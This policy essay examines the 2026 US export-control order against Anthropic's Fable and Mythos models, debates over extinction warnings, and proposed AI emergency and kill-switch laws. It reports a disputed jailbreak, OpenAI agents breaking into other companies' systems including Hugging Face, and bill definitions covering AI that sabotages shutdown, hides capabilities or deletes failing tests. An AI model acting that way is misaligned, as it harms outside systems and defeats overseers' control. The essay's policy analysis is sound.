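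The department used an "is informed" letter, in which officials privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, customer or use. Exporters normally learn of such requirements from public regulations. A requirement imposed by letter applies immediately, and officials don't have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner everywhere.

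The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal bases. One was a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That Act had replaced emergency powers as the main legal basis for American export controls, and although it was an ordinary statute, officials could use it to take a product off the market worldwide in a day.

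### The disputed jailbreak

The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way to get the model to ignore its guardrails. Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

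Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a handful of minor weaknesses, and that other public models, including OpenAI's, had similar ones. A security researcher who had seen the work said it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. One report, from a single source, said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with the company.

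Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the two sides applied different tests. Anthropic's defence assumes that a government should restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with others. The government may have assumed that a dangerous ability is enough reason to restrict a model, even if other models have the same ability. This second test would justify far more control, because almost every leading model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. It is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do. The last-chance argument supports it, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

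The administration may also have issued the June order to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This selective treatment looks like punishment, but it would also fit Sacks's account, in which only Anthropic had refused a request. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

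### Was it an export?

The legal argument is about whether a foreigner who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. The government's case begins with the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country. Technology here includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein argued that a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone mount a cyberattack. Officials could add that rivals can copy a model through "distillation", asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this.

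The opposing case is stronger on the blanket ban. A user never sees the model's weights or code. The department said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release of technology, and that potential access alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to the painstaking recovery of a program's readable source code from the version that computers run. The deemed export rule doesn't cover that version, although someone could in principle work backwards from it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. A regulation about military intelligence in a few countries is also a weak basis for cutting off everyone in Canada.

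A control on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend, but it would hardly have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have kept the company's foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to fix the fault, from doing their work.

Emergency powers would have been an even weaker basis. Trump had declared an emergency in 2019 over foreign threats to American communications technology, but that order was designed for imports, and IEEPA protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech relied on that protection when it sued over the Anthropic order. The government withdrew the Anthropic order a week later, which probably removed the need for a court to rule.

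Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law. It was unprecedented for an AI model but not for software in general, since Bernstein had needed an arms licence to publish a program in the 1990s.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

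*US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. In it, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases. The last promise covered future models as well as the two that Commerce had restricted, so the government kept some influence over products that did not yet exist when the order ended.

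OpenAI was more cooperative and faced similar but milder restrictions. At the government's request, it initially released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on "super intelligence", has said that the administration would probably impose export controls on another company that did not "cooperate". Cato objects that there is no published standard for what counts as failing to cooperate, and that a president could use the same power against a model because of its politics. The 2018 Act bars most ordinary challenges to an agency's decisions but not constitutional ones like Bernstein's, so Cato overstates the problem when it says that a company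 would have no way to go to court.

### The stated danger

Nobody in the government gave extinction as the reason for the June order. The letter cited military intelligence, Sacks talked about a cyber weapon, and Reuters reported concern about spies in China and Russia. Sacks was also unlikely to act on warnings of extinction, since he had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators.

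Anthropic is the closest connection to such warnings. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The letter his company received was secret and based on a competing account of the facts, with no outside assessment or published test.

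| Date | Measure | Kind | Was extinction a stated ground? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's reporting rules | Binding order | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| March 2024 | Gladstone's licensing and emergency powers | Proposal | Yes | Not adopted |
| November 2025 | MIRI's draft agreement | Proposal | Yes | No government has put it forward |
| June 2026 | Licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order | No | Lifted after 18 days |
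| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Yes | In committee |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary | Some signatories had warned of it | In effect, but unenforceable |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's delay | Voluntary | Loss of control | In effect |
| December 2026 | Sanders's speech | Speech | Yes | No legal effect |

None of the measures in this list that were openly justified by extinction has bound anyone, and the two that bound companies did not mention it. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, and extinction may have influenced officials who preferred to cite other reasons. Still, the pattern is some evidence against the view that fear of extinction is what persuades governments to act.

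### State control

The critics would say that warnings of extinction make people readier to accept state control, even when officials give other reasons for it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is good evidence that warnings lead to demands for suppression, since its sponsors quote them to justify prison sentences and a worldwide ban. After companies have spent years describing their products as potentially catastrophic, people may also find it less outrageous for a government to switch one off than they would have in 2022, which is the kind of change in belief that Higgs described.

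The June order fits this account badly, though. The administration behind it had boasted of freeing AI from bureaucracy. In the same month, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump created a voluntary process for developers to show their models to the government before release. The administration shared none of the views of those who worry about extinction, but it found a power over AI in export law and used it because of an alleged hacking risk. That supports the critics' fear of unchecked control over technology, but suggests that ordinary national security arguments are enough to produce it.

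Some binding halts have lasted longer than 18 days, but they apply to data centre construction. Luccioni and LaCroix, in a paper on public hostility to AI, report temporary halts in San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York state and Thailand. The stated reasons are local opposition, permits, and strain on land and electricity. People who want to slow AI down have so far achieved more by objecting to its strain on power supplies than by warning of existential danger.

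### A shield for the companies

A very different group of critics thinks that warnings of extinction help the companies that issue them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about speculative future dangers so that politicians will neglect proven ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. His evidence is that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

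Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, compare warnings about AI to a moral panic. In an ordinary moral panic, the authorities exaggerate the threat from a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their own product, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful and therefore valuable. The companies' executives then ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does.

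This explains why executives might welcome such talk, but the timing of events counts against the claim that it delayed regulation. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 included duties for general-purpose models that were not in the first draft of 2021. The Commission made its main proposal to weaken the Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and its stated reason was to help European business compete. Hoes and Gilardi also found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms.

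The warnings have also hurt the people who gave them. Sanders built his case from quotations by Amodei, Musk and Hassabis, and Anthropic's reputation for building dangerous models did not protect it in June. Amodei now wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes a broad federal law that would override the states' rules on AI. Someone trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to take these positions. A cynic could answer that a rule binding every company burdens the leading one least, which is a reasonable suspicion about the details of any such law.

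### Voluntary restraint

Leading companies have most often responded to warnings by restraining themselves. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January or later, and would not use any new advanced model to improve its successors for the first 14 days. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, assess its safety practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He wants the waiting periods to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow, so this looks like a response to the fear of losing control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he treats the size of the risk as dependent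 on developers' choices, which is why he prefers pacing to a ban.

OpenAI's pauses had a more ordinary cause. It suspended some training in August after its agents attacked another company's systems, Axios reported at the time. A company whose product has broken into another business has good reasons to pause, even if it isn't concerned about extinction.

Anthropic's restraint is small. It postponed one training run by at least six weeks, which Common Dreams described as "halting development" of its most advanced models. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he likens the announcement to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become overwhelmingly capable.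 On that assumption, a 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add about 12 to 18 months.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. In the documents for its stock market flotation in October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that this disclosure makes the delay itself believable, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

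The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness on a larger scale. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

It is also debatable how voluntary any of this is. Anthropic agreed to cooperate on future releases while the government was blocking two of its models, and Michael has since said what may happen to companies that do not cooperate. Cato calls this jawboning, meaning that officials use threats to get what they have no legal power to order. A promise made under such pressure can restrain a company about as much as an order would, but the company cannot appeal it and it has no expiry date.

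## Legal limits: what makes emergency powers end

A statute can give a company a right of appeal and an end date, both of which an informal promise to officials lacks. Legislators can write such limits in several ways, and there is better evidence about some than others.

### Triggers, findings, publication and scope

An objective trigger is a fact that someone other than the holder of the power can check, such as "at least ten people have died", rather than a judgment such as "the secretary believes that the public is at risk". It makes a pretext harder to find and lets a court test whether the condition was met. But the facts that are easiest to check, such as deaths, come too late if the danger is extinction. For that danger, a useful trigger would have to be an earlier sign, such as a test showing that an AI model can copy itself onto other computers.

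Independent fact-finding means that people who will not gain the emergency powers decide whether the trigger has occurred. Rossiter called for this in 1948. Independence is difficult when most of the people who understand a technology work for the company developing it or for the government, so an independent body needs staff and access to evidence before a crisis begins.

Published orders let outsiders see what the government has done and under which law. Officials can withhold dangerous details and still publish the rest, as the Department of Energy must when it classifies private information.

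Limits on scope specify which powers a government may use in a particular emergency. Without them, one declaration can activate hundreds of unrelated provisions, as Senate staff found in 1973. These limits have the best statistical support of these safeguards, because Bjørnskov and Voigt found that rights recovered more slowly where constitutions gave the executive more power.

### Necessity and proportionality

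Human rights treaties limit emergency measures even when a country's own law allows them. *Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Greene, 2020) sets out Article 15 of that convention. A government may suspend some rights in a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. It must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why, and report when the measures end. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, sets similar rules but also requires an official proclamation and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion.

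A measure is necessary only if no milder one would work, and proportionate only if its benefit justifies the intrusion. Suppose an AI system is attacking hospital computers. If blocking a few accounts would stop it, a worldwide shutdown is unnecessary. If only a shutdown would work, the government must still weigh the harm from the attack against the harm a shutdown would do to everyone who relies on the system, possibly including other hospitals. Circumstances can change, so a measure that was lawful when imposed may later become unlawful, even if it has no end date.

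Courts have applied these tests more strictly to what governments do than to whether an emergency exists. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely was disproportionate and discriminatory, but only one of the nine judges rejected the government's claim of an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights largely agreed in 2009. It said a government need not wait for disaster to strike, and that the court's past rulings had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. A government that feared extinction could therefore probably justify emergency powers to the European court for years, if each measure was narrow enough. The UN's Human Rights Committee, however, does require an emergency to be temporary.

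Greene thinks governments should declare emergencies openly. If they pretend conditions are normal, he argues, courts stretch ordinary law to fit the new measures, and the lower standard of rights remains afterwards. His example is the US Supreme Court's approval of the wartime detention of Japanese Americans. Martin Scheinin, a human rights lawyer whom Greene quotes, prefers to handle crises through ordinary law because emergency powers are so easily abused.

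### Making a power lapse

Some laws make an emergency declaration lapse within days or weeks unless the legislature approves it, so supporters need the votes to continue it, instead of opponents needing the votes to end it. In March 2019, 59 of 100 senators voted to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, as the House had already done. Trump vetoed the measure, and the emergency continued because overriding him would have taken 67 Senate votes. If the law had required Congress to approve the declaration, the same votes would have ended it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress's main way to keep control of a power without needing the president's signature has been to make it lapse.

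A sunset clause forces a later decision in the same way, but that decision may not involve a real review. About three dozen American states passed laws that closed agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. When Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990, roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended those laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas, which gave the reviews to a commission with its own staff, kept its system and has abolished dozens of agencies. John Finn, who studied sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws in 2010, doubted that they had produced much serious deliberation.

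Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 shows how a legislature can review one emergency law while the main restrictions rest on another. The Act had a two-year limit and required a vote every six months. The House of Commons renewed it by 330 votes to 24 that September, after a debate of about 90 minutes in which members could not amend it. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a public health law of 1984, so the vote did not decide whether those rules continued.

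Attempts to renew these powers can fail. In June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected a bill to extend the surveillance law behind PRISM by 218 votes to 198, according to wtfvote.us (2026), a site that tracks Congress. The defeat did not necessarily end the law, since its supporters can try again.

A high renewal rate is weak evidence of a bad review, because careful legislators should renew a power that people still need. Whether they saw new evidence and changed the terms is a better test. By that test, the 2015 renewal of section 215 was a real review, unlike the renewals before Snowden's disclosures.

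### Ackerman's rising majorities

The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger version in a 2004 article and in *Before the Next Attack* (2006). A president could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60%, the following two 70%, and every later extension 80%. As the emergency went on, fewer opponents would be needed to end it, and a president would need support from other parties to keep it.

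No country has adopted Ackerman's full scheme of rising majorities, but past votes suggest how it would work. After the Nice attack in July 2016, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 489 votes to 26, enough to pass even the 80% test. The Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act in March 2021 by 484 to 76, or 86%. But the US House renewed section 215 in 2011 with only 62% of the vote, so Ackerman's rule would have ended it two years before Snowden's disclosures. The scheme would probably end powers whose support had faded but do little while legislators were still frightened.

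South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60% of the National Assembly to approve any extension after the first. During the pandemic, the government instead used an ordinary disaster law, which let a minister extend the state of disaster month by month without a parliamentary vote. The state of disaster lasted more than two years. Officials have a reason to avoid a strict emergency procedure when an easier one is available.

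Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorism, which he thought could terrify a country without threatening to overthrow its government. Under his final rule, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency. This protects well against emergency powers that are no longer needed, but it is a serious risk if the danger is still growing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would let the government shut down AI systems and would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their own. An emergency order would work in five steps.

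1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and, where practicable, notify users.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
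4. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.
5. A company that disobeys can face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Over 18 days, the length of the June order against Anthropic, that would be $360 million.

The order has no end date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. Congress would receive a report but would not vote.

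Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, which is fairly easy to check. They also include cases where a system sabotages a shutdown or hides what it can do. The broadest category is loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault would arguably qualify. The response would have to be proportionate, but a Secretary who wanted to intervene would soon find an incident that qualified.

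The bill may also miss the most important cases. It excludes incidents within structured testing and covers only companies that offer their systems to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, using a model that OpenAI had not released. To be covered, a company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that requirement could exempt a powerful new model until the year after its release. The Secretary could change these definitions by regulation, but would then be deciding who is subject to the Secretary's own power.

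Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill the same day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would expire after 45 days if the finding is preliminary, or 90 days if it is final. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each order to include the conditions under which the Secretary could lift it.

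| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | Clear for deaths and damage, vague for loss of control | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Independent finding | None | None required, though licensed outside assessors must report imminent risks |
| Vote by Congress | None, early or later | None, early or later |
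| End date | None | 45 or 90 days |
| Renewal | Not needed | The Secretary alone, after a fresh finding |
| Court review | Yes, but the bill does not say who must prove the case | Yes, after a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order |
| Publication | Notice to users and a report to Congress | Congress receives every order |
| Scope | One company's system, with a proportionate response | One developer's models, including those used internally |

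The Kill Switch Act is strongest on scope, because it gives officials no power over the press, the courts or people's movements. It would also be more open than the secret letter to Anthropic. It is weakest on how the power ends. The FRONTIER Act is clearly better on that point, but the Secretary could keep renewing an order without anyone else's approval, as presidents have renewed the Iran emergency.

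The sponsors of the Lieu-Moran bill argue that no law now guarantees that anyone can switch off a dangerous model. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". That is a good argument for creating a specific shutdown power, with a way to appeal its use, but the bill would leave officials free to use export law again. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, although officials could still cite other grounds. Lieu's office also quotes a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability, but who should be able to order a shutdown is a separate question.

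In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu describes the bill as a targeted measure that would not prevent anyone from building a model, rather than as a step towards a ban. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI supports it as a first step against the risk of extinction.

Critics doubt that the power would be used well or in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He adds that companies might aim for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, and that American law does not govern Chinese systems. He also thinks that giving the government an off switch for any communications technology endangers free speech. The speech argument is the strongest, because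 a president could shut down a model because he disliked its answers and claim there had been a loss of control. A court might eventually rule against the shutdown, but the model would stay off until then.

Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. That seems wrong, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. He will join the House Democratic leadership that month.

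### Cato's limits and China's plans

In October the Cato Institute proposed four limits, aimed mainly at state governors:

- Objective, verifiable findings should trigger the powers, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
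- The law should list which emergency powers apply to AI, and leave out the most sweeping, such as seizing property.

Cato has a good reason to start with the states, because many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor may therefore already be able to declare an AI emergency. The Kill Switch Act would meet only the limit on scope, and only roughly. The FRONTIER Act would add an end date and a requirement for fresh evidence, but it would not require a vote.

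Cato says these limits would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a crisis, but that is doubtful if an outside body must verify the facts first. Cato also says a company's own warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, yet the company may be the only one that knows what its model is doing. A law could solve this by allowing a very short first order based on the company's warning and requiring an independent finding for any longer order.

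China has concentrated on preparing for an emergency. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to tests, thresholds and the precautions they will take when a model crosses one. Such thresholds would make better triggers for emergency powers than a definition written during a crisis.

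This approach has an advantage over the American one, because officials and companies would know their jobs beforehand. Under China's emergency law, measures should also fit the danger and end when it is under control. But no independent legislature or court can force the government to end them. The same regulators require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a system for detecting dangerous models could also help suppress political speech.

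### When a power expires too soon

The hardest objection to all these time limits is that a dangerous technology stays dangerous after they expire. A model that could help someone make a pathogen will be just as capable when a 90-day order lapses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials issue 100 orders, and in 20 cases the danger lasts beyond the deadline. Congress renews 15 of those orders but fails to agree on the other five. Without a deadline, officials would have kept 40 of the other 80 orders for no good reason. The deadline therefore removes 40 needless restrictions but also lifts five that are still needed. That is probably a good trade if the worst result of lifting a restriction too early is a cyberattack that engineers can repair. But it is a terrible trade if each early lifting carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, because the five together carry a chance of almost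 5%.

Defenders of time limits reply that a danger lasting for years calls for ordinary legislation. Legislators can then hear evidence, consider milder measures and debate openly what they are giving up. Congress eventually did this with fentanyl. The reply is sound for most slow dangers, but Greene warns that ordinary law can make an exceptional measure permanent. Such laws therefore need limits on scope and regular reviews too.

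The reply fails if the legislature can't act in time. When alarm about AI rose in September 2026, the House had one week left before its election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the Speaker said AI legislation could not be rushed. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers were promoting new proposals, but found little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass a law on AI models. *Congress moves at tech pace* is more hopeful, because the core of the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Four months later, however, the bill had not become law.

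A column in The Progressive, the magazine that the US government sued in 1979, calls for authority to shut down a dangerous system "the moment a crisis begins" and suggests keeping legislation ready to pass. Britain prepared legislation this way in 2011, with draft bills to let the police hold terrorism suspects for longer in an emergency. A parliamentary committee doubted that the plan would work, partly because Parliament might not be sitting and members could hardly debate the case without prejudicing a trial.

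A better answer is to make the authority permanent and each order temporary. Officials could then act in a crisis without a new law, and after an order lapsed they could issue another if new evidence appeared. Congress could also guarantee itself a prompt vote on every extension, without amendments or a filibuster.

A guaranteed vote can still end in deadlock, so the law must specify what happens then. Under a bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could release a model if the government missed its deadline for reviewing it. That default is sensible for most products but wrong when an independent body has found a credible danger of mass death, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. In that case, I think the general shutdown should lapse but a ban on releasing the weights should continue until Congress votes.
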